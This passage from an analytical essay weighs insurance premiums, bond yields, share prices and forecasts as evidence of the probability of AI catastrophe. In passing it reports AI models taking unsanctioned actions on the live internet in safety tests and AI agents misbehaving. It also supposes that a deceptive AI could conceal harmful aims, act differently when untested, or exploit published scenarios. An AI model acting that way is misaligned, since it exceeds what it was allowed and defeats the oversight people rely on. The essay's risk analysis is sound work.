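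None of these figures is the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control. A loss of $300 million would use up the policy. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that size, though a policy limited to catastrophic risks would not have covered it. Five leading developers over the four years since chatbots came into mass use make 20 developer-years, so that one loss above $300 million gives a rate of 5% per developer per year. An insurer thinking only of ordinary lawsuits could have arrived at a price in this range.

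The policy would also pay only for harm that a court or settlement attributed to the developer. It would pay nothing if a terrorist used an AI system to cause a disaster and the developer was not held liable, or if AI agents from many companies together caused a financial crash and nobody could trace the cause.

To estimate the chance of a loss much larger than $300 million, an analyst has to assume how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. Starting from the 3.5% figure, if a loss ten times larger is ten times rarer, the chance of a $1 trillion loss, the amount of damage in Carlsmith's fourth step, is 0.001% a year. The chance rises to 0.06% a year if a loss has to be a hundred times larger to be ten times rarer. These estimates differ by a factor of 58, and an analyst cannot use the premium to choose between them.

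### Can insurers price this risk?

Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University argued in 2025 that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Their main evidence is cyber insurance, where, according to CSIS, they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security, enforced their requirements inconsistently, and may have helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Insurers never had good tools for checking a client's defences, so they could not reliably charge careless clients more than careful ones.

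In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) accepts much of this but replies that crude prices are still useful. Premiums based only on a company's size, its sector and how widely it deploys its systems still rise as the company does more and so takes on more risk. Cyber insurers have kept total claims below total premiums with rough measures like these. Trout adds that cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously, and that AI systems are much cheaper to test to breaking point than nuclear plants.

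Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, which sells AI insurance. Trout discloses this in the article and adds that the research preceded the job and that AIUC did not fund it. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout and AIUC's founders, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, make a similar case and describe AIUC's work on the standards, audits and risk models that insurers would need. AIUC would benefit if people believed that insurers can price AI risk, which is a reason for caution about Trout's optimism. It is less of a reason to doubt the 6% to 10% figure, because a high price makes it harder to persuade legislators to require insurance.

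Schwarcz and Wolff mainly ask whether insurance makes companies behave better. Estimating a probability requires less accurate pricing, because the average price could be right even if every individual price were wrong. Suppose one developer has a 1% yearly chance of a large loss and another has a 9% chance. An insurer who cannot tell them apart and charges both for a 5% chance is right on average, but its prices give neither developer a reason to be more careful. If the safer developer knows it is overpaying and drops its cover, the insurer is left charging for a 5% chance of loss when its remaining client has a 9% chance.

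The comparison with cyber insurance is weaker for catastrophes than Trout suggests. Cyber insurers see many claims every year and can correct their average price quickly, but insurers of AI catastrophes would have only a handful of frontier developers to cover and few or no claims. They would still learn faster than the nuclear insurers did, if prices were as high as Trout reports. At 6% to 10% of the limit, 10 to 17 developer-years of premiums would cover one full loss, compared with 380 reactor-years at the 1973 nuclear premium. If losses were independent, an insurer with five clients would have a 17% chance of going ten years without a full loss at a true rate of 3.5% per client per year, and a 5% chance at 5.8%.

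Testing could provide some information before any losses occur. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. Insurers badly need frequencies like this, but this one doesn't measure how much damage such actions would do outside a test. Applying it outside tests also requires assuming that models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. Insurers may not be able to run the tests themselves. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that developers' restrictions on access and outdated public benchmarks left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

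Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries will prove exaggerated. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market for AI insurance will develop, as one did for cyber risk. They may well be right about false outputs and defective software. But cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and cyber insurers still exclude or limit many catastrophic scenarios.

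### Would mandatory insurance produce a better price?

Requiring developers to insure against catastrophic AI risk would be the most direct way to get a price for it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for compulsory liability insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's. How much the premiums could tell us about the risk would depend on the scheme's design.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares two versions of an insurance requirement. One would require many companies to carry policies of about $100 million covering a wide range of harms, with exclusions allowed. Trout expects several insurers to compete for customers by keeping prices low, and to wait and see what claims arrive. They would also exclude catastrophes if they could, so the premium would mostly reflect the risk of ordinary lawsuits.

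Trout prefers to require only the few most advanced developers to buy cover, but with limits of $2 billion or more for named catastrophic risks. Developers could not use captives (subsidiaries that insure their parent company), so that no developer could set its own premium. Because ordinary insurers would not offer so much cover, the government would either encourage developers to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or force insurers to sell the cover through a joint pool.

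Either arrangement would make the price harder to interpret. A mutual's premiums might reveal as little as Nuclear Mutual's did, because a mutual can refund premiums and can charge its members extra after a loss. A joint pool would have a monopoly, like the nuclear liability pool, and would probably charge more than a mutual, so its premium would give only a loose upper limit on the insurers' estimate of the risk.

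CSIS describes a July 2026 report with 37 authors, some of whom work in the insurance industry (at AIUC, Aon and QBE, for example) and others at OpenAI, Anthropic or the think tank RAND. The report outlines a scheme that would divide AI losses into layers. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, and an industry-financed fund would cover losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars. In the similar American scheme for nuclear reactors, owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, so that layer has no advance premium. If AI developers did the same, the market would price only the first $500 million, the part least relevant to a catastrophe. A mutual insurer owned by the developers could provide some of the missing prices by buying reinsurance from outside investors for several narrow layers above that amount. Each layer's price would then put a ceiling on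 the probability of a loss exceeding that layer.

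## Interest rates, share prices and forecasts of AI catastrophe

The risk of human extinction could affect interest rates, even though nobody could collect on an insurance policy against it. A lender gives up money now to get more back later, and the repayment is worthless if everyone is dead. If investors thought extinction was likely within thirty years, they would want much more interest on a thirty-year loan. Economists have therefore looked at the market for government bonds for evidence of what investors believe about AI.

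### The interest-rate argument

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard model of how people choose between spending and saving. People would rather have money sooner than later. They also expect to be richer in future, when an extra dollar will matter less to them, and they might not live to spend it. Interest has to make up for all of this, so approximately:

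real interest rate = impatience + growth ÷ σ + yearly risk of extinction

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation, and growth means growth in consumption per person. σ measures how readily people shift spending between years when interest rates change. Chow and colleagues count extinction risk as part of impatience because the two have the same effect.

If σ is 1 and impatience and growth are both 1%, the real rate is 2%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it to about 3%, because a lender survives to collect in only 99 cases out of 100 and the repayment has to be larger by a factor of 1/0.99. Without that risk, AI that made the economy grow by 30% a year would raise the real rate to 31%.

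Very good and very bad outcomes both raise real interest rates, so a high rate doesn't show which one investors expect. A low rate would be evidence that they expect neither. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

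Their data support the growth term. They used inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, from the United States since 1999, Britain since 1985, Canada since 1991 and Australia since 1995. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, although the periods overlap, so the graphs show fewer independent observations than points. They found similar results when they calculated real rates for 89 countries from surveys of professional forecasters.

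The extinction term has much less support, because bond markets have never traded during a widely recognised rise in extinction risk. Chow and colleagues rely on research linking people's saving to their risk of death. But someone who expects to die young can still save for their children, whereas saving for them would be pointless before an extinction.

Some economists instead doubt that faster growth would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. Chow and colleagues accept a related point: if AI kept creating new goods that people wanted, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich they became, and growth would not raise rates. Extinction risk would still raise them, so if this objection is correct, interest rates measure extinction risk more cleanly than the original argument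 suggests.

The risk of extinction raises real interest rates, but the risk of a catastrophe that most people survive can lower them. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) notes that a safe bond is especially valuable if it keeps paying when people are poor. With σ at 1, halving everyone's consumption doubles the value of an extra dollar. A 1% yearly chance of such a disaster would therefore lower the real rate by about one percentage point. This would cancel the effect of a 1% yearly chance of extinction, so investors who saw both risks as equally likely would accept the same rate as investors who saw neither.

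### Real yields in 2026

Real interest rates across major economies reached their highest level in more than a decade in August 2026 (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The yield on thirty-year inflation-linked US bonds rose from an average of 2.58% in December 2025 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026) to 3.02% on 20 August (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

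With the assumptions above, a real yield of 3% allows for a 1% yearly risk of extinction, or 26% over thirty years. But economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2, so growth of 1% could add anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percentage points to the rate. The yield allows for a 1.5% yearly risk if σ is 2, but if σ is 0.2, the formula predicts a rate of 6% before adding any risk of extinction.

Uncertainty about growth makes the calculation even less precise, because people save more when they are unsure of the future, which lowers rates. In a version of the formula that includes this effect, uncertainty of ten percentage points about yearly growth lowers the rate by half a percentage point if σ is 1 and by two points if σ is 0.5. The level of real rates is therefore very weak evidence about extinction risk.

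Changes in yields are more informative, because impatience probably doesn't change much from week to week. Andrews and Farboodi examined US yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the decline came around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus also moved their median date for general AI earlier.

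To test whether chance could explain the pattern, the researchers repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the fall was still statistically significant over a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, but not over one of 30 days either side.

In their simplest model, the average release lowered either expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome could be extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters. A fall in perceived extinction risk is a strange explanation, because it would mean that investors worry less about extinction when AI advances faster than expected. Thirty such falls would add up to 2.9 points, so unless some later reversed, investors would have had to start with a yearly risk about as large as today's ten-year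 real yield.

Other explanations don't involve extinction. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether the falls in yields mean that investors expect slower growth. Good news about AI might instead make government bonds safer by improving the government's expected finances. It might also enrich wealthy households, which save more of their income and buy more bonds. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

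Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", studied the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, the same increase that a newly recognised 1% yearly risk of extinction would produce. But the paper's own estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases, so the rise must have happened at other times. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise. This method would miss any increase in investors' worry about AI between releases, for example after an accident.

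The further rise in 2026 had several obvious causes. Ma (2026), in *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt*, mentions heavy borrowing by AI companies, a US budget deficit of about $2 trillion, and the Iran war, which raised oil prices and expected interest rates. About 80% of finance experts in an October survey agreed that worsening government finances had contributed substantially (Clark Center Forum, *What is Driving Up Yields?*, 2026).

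Shares in AI companies fell sharply in early November, when investors feared tighter regulation and fewer permits for data centres. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that long-term yields barely moved, and took this as evidence that government debt, not borrowing by AI companies, had been driving them up. The episode is also weak evidence that yields didn't include a large premium for extinction by AI, because the prospect of slower AI development should have reduced that premium and lowered yields.

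### Who could profit from being right

A market price is most informative when people who know better can make money by correcting it. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to the January 2023 argument, argues that they cannot do so here, because a bet on imminent transformative AI ties up investors' money until they are either dead or too rich to care about the winnings. The sensible response is to spend more now, but no individual spends enough to move interest rates. A comment on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the same argument, adds that nobody will pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

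An investor could still profit by betting that others will become worried before a catastrophe happens. If the thirty-year real yield rose from 3% to 4%, a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years would lose a quarter of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would gain. But the profit depends on what other investors come to believe, not on whether AI will kill everyone. If they never become worried, the trader loses money every year until the catastrophe and cannot collect afterwards.

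Low interest rates could mean that investors have never considered extinction, just as insurers covered terrorism at no extra charge before 2001. Chow and colleagues point out that rates would respond even if ordinary savers ignored the future, as long as traders in financial markets foresaw it. This argument is stronger for growth than for extinction, because a trader who foresees rapid growth has many other ways to profit.

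### AI developers' share prices

Investors in AI companies have a strong incentive to study how the technology will develop, but a share price depends on gains and losses to shareholders, not harm to others. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, however much damage the company does.

Suppose a company can develop AI slowly and be worth $1.5 trillion. If it goes faster, it has a 90% chance of being worth $2 trillion and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that bankrupts it and does $10 trillion of damage to other people. The faster plan is worth 0.9 × $2 trillion = $1.8 trillion to shareholders, so the share price should rise by 20% when the company adopts it. The expected damage to everyone else is $1 trillion, more than three times what the shareholders gain.

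The risk of a disaster lowers a company's share price only if the company would bear some of the cost, through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) adds that investors demand a higher return across the market only for risks that affect many companies at once, because they can protect themselves against one company's troubles by owning shares in others. Extinction would affect every company, but that also means investors have no reason to sell AI shares and buy something else.

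In its filing to go public, Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to pay. Shareholders would lose at most their investment, so the share price doesn't reflect any damage beyond the company's insurance and assets, which victims or governments would have to bear.

A developer's staff could doubt that its strongest unreleased model can be released safely while investors bid up its shares, and both groups could be right. A model that is too powerful to control easily in tests is bad news about safety, but it also suggests that the company will have very valuable products if it solves the control problem. The employees' doubts would be worth taking seriously because they would have seen the model and outside investors would not. It would still be hard to turn those doubts into a probability of catastrophe, since an employee might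 oppose releasing a model because of a lesser harm, such as helping criminals steal money.

A share price can even move in the same direction as the risk. In the November sell-off, AI shares fell because investors expected more regulation, which might make AI safer. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) suggests that investors who fear AI will destroy their livelihoods may buy AI shares as protection, which raises the price. In that model, the risk of extinction only partly offsets this effect.

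### Prediction markets

A typical prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents usually suggests a 5% chance. A contract on human extinction should trade close to zero whatever traders believe about the risk, because buyers would not be alive to collect the payout.

Contracts on smaller catastrophes can pay out, but their prices can be too high because they tie up traders' money. Suppose a contract on an AI disaster that kills a million people within four years trades at 17 cents. A trader who is certain it won't happen can bet 83 cents against it and collect $1 after four years, a return of about 4.8% a year. Two-year US government bonds yielded 4.86% in early December 2026, so the trader would do better to buy those. Unless the exchange pays interest on the money it holds, the price could stay at 17 cents even if every trader thought the disaster impossible.

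Metaculus avoids this problem because its users do not stake money, but no one would be left to score their forecasts if extinction occurred. A forecaster who always gives extinction a probability of zero will therefore have a perfect record on every extinction question that is scored.

One workaround is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet is in effect a loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. Anyone who could borrow at a lower rate would do better to take an ordinary loan, however likely doom is, because neither debt would be repaid if the world ended. The terms therefore don't show how likely Yudkowsky thought doom by 2030 was. Larger bets of this kind would be hard to arrange, because the lender has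 to trust the borrower to save for a repayment the borrower expects never to make.

Traders can also bet on an earlier warning sign, such as an AI system causing $1 billion of damage. Such a contract pays out while everyone is still alive, but its price gives only the probability of the warning sign, and estimating the chance of extinction from it requires a model. Another proposal, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of a separate group of skilled forecasters. This gives them a reason to think carefully about a question that nobody can ever score, but it also rewards them for agreeing when both groups make the same mistake.

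### Forecasting tournaments

The best-known tournament on these questions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). They made and discussed forecasts in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

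The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at about 3%. Both groups stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Survey estimates also depend on the question and who answers it. Chow and colleagues cite another 2022 survey, in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That outcome is broader than extinction, and the question assumed that somebody would build human-level AI. Researchers who were worried about AI may also have been more likely to respond.

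In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk, and asked them to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The "concerned" group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because of that selection, the gap does not show that experts and superforecasters in general had moved further apart since 2022.

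By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. For example, language models scored much higher than participants had expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

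These results count somewhat in the experts' favour, but less than three independent successes would. Scores on all three tests rose because the same models improved, so a forecaster who was wrong about one would probably be wrong about the others. The questions also concern what AI can do, and someone could predict that well but still misjudge whether AI will kill everyone. But if the superforecasters' estimate was 0.4% partly because they expected slow progress, it was too low by their own reasoning.

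Interest rates cannot settle the disagreement. The table converts each forecast into a constant yearly risk over about 78 years and shows how much that risk would add to real interest rates if every investor believed the forecast. The table counts the later project's existential catastrophes as extinctions, although some might leave people alive.

| Group | Chance by 2100 | Chance per year | Added to the real rate |
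|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group, later project | 0.12% | 0.0015% | 0.0015 points |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.4% | 0.005% | 0.005 points |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 0.04% | 0.04 points |
| Concerned group, later project | 20% | 0.29% | 0.29 points |

The thirty-year real yield rose by 0.44 points between December 2025 and August 2026, more than even the concerned group's forecast would add. Bond yields would be almost the same whether all investors agreed with the AI experts or with the superforecasters. Yields would be more informative if investors expected a large risk soon. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years would add 2.2 points to the ten-year real yield, leaving only about 0.7 points of the current 2.91% to be explained by impatience, growth and all other factors.

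## Ways to combine and calibrate the two kinds of estimate

A fault tree tends to leave out paths to disaster, while a market price includes charges unrelated to the probability. Because the two errors have different causes, an analyst with both estimates should be able to judge the probability more accurately than an analyst with only one. The size of the improvement depends on what the analyst knows about how each estimate was produced.

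### Allowing for a mistake in the tree

A risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the case in which it is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a fault tree puts the yearly chance of some AI disaster at one in a million. Suppose also that the tree has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and that the yearly chance of disaster is 1% if the tree is flawed. (All three inputs are invented.) The total yearly chance is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001, or about one in 10,000. The possible flaw accounts for 99% of this, so more work on the tree would hardly change the total unless it made a flaw less likely.

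A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis that put the chance of the RHIC particle collider creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in that argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

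Two researchers found a flaw in the RHIC analysis after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. The corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in an argument does not always mean the risk is larger than estimated.

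The hardest input to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, but a price can sometimes supply it. Suppose that in 1981 someone had given the Reactor Safety Study a 10% chance of being seriously wrong (an invented figure) and used the insurers' 1 in 400 as the chance of disaster in that case. The combined estimate would have been 0.9 × 0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,400 per reactor-year. The insurers' figure contributes 85% of the total despite its 10% weight. This approach fails if the insurers have also overlooked the risk, as they did with terrorism before 2001.

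The correction raises very small probabilities because almost any alternative is higher. For larger ones it can go either way. If Carlsmith's 5% chain had a 30% chance of being flawed, the corrected figure would be 3.5% if the chance of catastrophe in that case were zero, and 9.5% if it were 20%. (These inputs are also invented.)

A second safety argument helps if it would still hold when the first one failed. In the one-in-a-million example, adding an independent argument with a 1% chance of being flawed would leave a 1 in 10,000 chance that both were flawed, and the total risk would fall to about two in a million. Physicists defended the Large Hadron Collider this way. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, and also that if dangerous ones were possible, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

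### Averaging on a logarithmic scale

When estimates differ by orders of magnitude, analysts often take the geometric mean, which amounts to averaging the logarithms. The geometric mean of the engineers' and insurers' reactor estimates is √(1/20,000 × 1/400), or about 1 in 2,800. Worldwide accident counts give between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 5,000, depending on which accidents one includes, so the combined figure looks very accurate.

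Much of this agreement is luck. The geometric mean is 1 in 5,900 if we use the top layer of Denenberg's premiums instead of the 1981 figure, and 1 in 1,500 if we use Dubin and Rothwell's 0.9%. The worldwide record also includes Soviet reactors, which the American engineers and insurers were not describing.

The geometric mean does worse in a second test, on catastrophe bonds. From 2001 to 2022, the models predicted yearly losses of $2.27 per $100 of cover, and investors charged $6.49. The geometric mean of the two is $3.84, but actual losses were $1.57, so the models alone were closer. The method fails for terrorism before 2001 because one of the estimates was zero, which makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other estimate is. Reviewers had also called the Reactor Safety Study's use of the method arbitrary.

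*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the correct way to combine two probabilities depends on what each represents and how the sources are related. The table applies three of the paper's rules to the reactor estimates. The starting probabilities in the last two rows are invented.

| Rule | When it is correct | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | One source is right, and each is equally likely to be | 1 in 780 |
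| Geometric mean | The sources have separate evidence, and both exaggerate its strength by a factor of two | 1 in 2,800 |
| Multiply the odds, correcting for a shared starting point of 1 in 1,000 | The sources have separate evidence and report it accurately | 1 in 8,000 |
| The same, with a starting point of 1 in 100 | The same | 1 in 80,000 |

The last result is lower than either estimate. If engineers and insurers both started at 1 in 100 and each found separate reasons to think accidents rarer, someone who knew both sets of reasons should give a lower estimate than either group. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates this with a coin that could have any bias. An expert who sees it land heads once should put the chance of heads at 2/3. If two experts each see a different toss land heads, both say 2/3, but their combined evidence supports 3/4.

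*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the logarithm of the odds measures the strength of evidence, so averaging it gives the opinion of someone who has seen an average amount of evidence. Someone who had seen all the evidence would add the separate pieces instead.

Forecasters therefore often "extremize" an average of forecasts, meaning they push it further from its starting point. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), a small push is more likely to help than harm when forecasters differ in how much they know. But the usual formulas push away from 50%, which is a poor starting point for a reactor accident. Multiplying the two reactor odds without correcting for the starting point gives 1 in 8 million.

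Averaging the probabilities makes more sense if one source is wrong. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%. The correction by Ord and colleagues also averages probabilities, because an argument is either sound or flawed. This correction and the geometric mean can give very different answers, so an analyst has to decide whether the tree and the price are two partial views of the same risk or one of them is mistaken.

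Analysts should remove known biases, such as an insurer's loading, before pooling the estimates. If half (an invented share) of the insurers' 1 in 400 were a charge for uncertainty, the corrected 1 in 800 would combine with the engineers' estimate to give 1 in 4,000. Weights are useful when one source may exaggerate its evidence more than the other. Giving the engineers three-quarters of the weight in the original calculation produces 1 in 7,500, and giving the insurers three-quarters produces 1 in 1,100. For AI catastrophe, neither method has a record from which to estimate the weights.

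A second estimate also adds less when it relies on the same information as the first. If bond investors just charge 2.5 times the modelled loss, the geometric mean of the price and the modelled loss will be 58% above the model's figure, even though the investors have contributed no new information.

### Scoring AI incidents as near misses

Near misses could provide some of the missing record. Analysts score a reactor near miss, or precursor, by the chance that the rest of the accident would have followed. In the invented plant from the opening example, which has two backup pumps and a shared water tank, the backup fails in 0.16% of pipe breaks. A pipe break there therefore scores 0.0016 even if the backup works. If one pump is out for maintenance when the pipe breaks, the core is damaged if the other pump fails (probability 0.01) or the tank is empty (0.0005), so the event scores about 0.0105.

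A fault can receive a score even if no accident begins. If one pump is unavailable for a month and pipes break once in 100 years, the chance of a break during that month is about 0.0008, and the score is 0.0008 × 0.0105, or roughly 1 in 120,000. Taylor notes that the NRC's yearly sum of such scores is not a probability, since it came to 1.05 for 1979, and that many minor events can produce the same sum as one or two serious ones.

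By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). To score them, an analyst would first have to choose a top event, such as a loss of $300 million. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 19 cases represent one year of one developer's operations, and that 17 of them each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to such a loss and the other two each had a 1 in 1,000 chance. The total is 0.00217, or about 0.2% per developer per year.

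That is below the 0.6% to 5.8% implied by the price that insurers mentioned for a policy of about this size. But two incidents account for 92% of the total. If each instead had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to the loss, the total would be 2%, which is within the insurers' range. Whether the two methods agree would therefore depend on how those two incidents are judged.

To make that judgment, the analyst would need to know what stopped each incident. If a monitoring system caught an agent, the score depends on how often that system fails. If the agent stopped only because it had finished its task, the score depends on how much harm an agent with a different task might have done. Reactor analysts can look up the failure rate of a pump, but few comparable figures exist for AI safeguards.

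A detailed model may not be necessary. The risk model for the Leibstadt reactor in Switzerland has 4,260 fault trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation. Wheatley and colleagues propose using much simpler generic models to score events to the nearest order of magnitude. Several independent teams could score AI incidents this way and publish their disagreements.

The scores would also be only as complete as the reports. American reactor owners must report certain events, but changes in the reporting rules still made it hard for Taylor to compare minor precursors across decades. AI developers have much more discretion over what they report. A company that became more candid would appear to become more dangerous, and an outsider would not know how many agents had run without incident. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants worried about developers publicising successes but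 not failures. The participants suggested legal protection for good-faith disclosure and a neutral body to collect reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation.

Even with complete reports, the comparison with reactors has limits. The NRC could pool two decades of experience because reactors change slowly, whereas an AI developer may replace its main model several times a year. An AI system concealing harmful aims would also avoid small misbehaviour that might expose it, so a falling total could mean safer systems or better concealment.

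### Separating scenario writers from underwriters

Precursors reveal only the paths to catastrophe that past events have already started down. To cover other paths, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes that have never happened, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost.

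The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism in an annual "data call" (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Officials write a scenario, and insurers estimate the losses. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. The 2026 scenario combines an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Estimated losses exceeded $240 billion for an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants. The terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

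The data call covers losses but not probabilities, so it is a precedent for only half of the proposal, probably the easier half. An insurer can look up which buildings it covers near a given address, but it has no similar records for estimating how often terrorists will attack data centres.

*Dark Speculation* sets out the full proposal as a mathematical model. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Each kind of catastrophe strikes at random at some average rate, so its expected yearly loss is the rate times the average damage. Writing a scenario moves a catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined one, where underwriters can put numbers on it. An analyst who skips the exercise might still notice a share π of the imagined risk, and so would underestimate expected losses by

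(1 − π) × rate × average damage

added up over all the scenarios. Suppose underwriters give one scenario a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and damage of $10 billion, and another a chance of 1 in 1,000 and damage of $100 billion. The expected losses are $50 million and $100 million a year. An analyst who would have noticed 30% of this risk without the exercise misses the other $105 million. (All of these inputs are invented.)

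Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to stop a frightening story from inflating its own probability. In the model, separation helps if underwriters judge the frequency of large disasters more accurately than that of small ones, but the model only assumes that they do. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the exercise could push the estimate past the point at which a regulator would ban a system, a mistake that an analyst who did not take part might have avoided.

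In the model, richer detail makes the underwriters' loss estimates less scattered but does not change their average. Errors in those estimates cancel out on average by assumption, and the model has no term for Tversky and Kahneman's finding that added detail makes a story seem more likely than it is.

Detail also makes a scenario's probability harder to interpret. One of the Treasury's scenarios was a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a particular Tuesday. The chance of exactly that event is practically zero, so underwriters would have to treat the scenario as an example of a wider class, such as radioactive bombs in American cities. Their estimates would depend on how wide they made the class, and if the classes for two scenarios overlapped, adding the probabilities would count some disasters twice.

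Carpenter and colleagues have not tested the procedure on real underwriters, so nobody knows whether the resulting probabilities would be accurate. They also acknowledge other limits. Real attacks may cluster after somebody discovers a new software flaw, but the model treats them as independent. A hostile AI might learn from published scenarios and choose a harm that nobody had described, which is a reason to keep some scenarios secret. The estimate omits catastrophes that nobody has imagined, and a long list of scenarios could make people overconfident that few are missing.

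A trial could start with smaller events whose outcomes will be known within a year, such as particular kinds of cyberattack. One group of underwriters would price a one-line description, a second would price a detailed story written by someone else, and a third would write its own scenarios and price them. The results would show whether detail improves accuracy, and whether having different people write and price the scenarios does.

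### Asking insurers to price the tree's own event

The nuclear comparison was confusing partly because the engineers estimated the chance of a core melt while the insurers priced damage claims. For AI, a fault tree and an insurance contract could define the same event, such as one developer's systems causing over $100 million of damage in a year. Insurers could then quote for successive layers of loss, and the modellers could compare each quote with the price implied by their fault tree.

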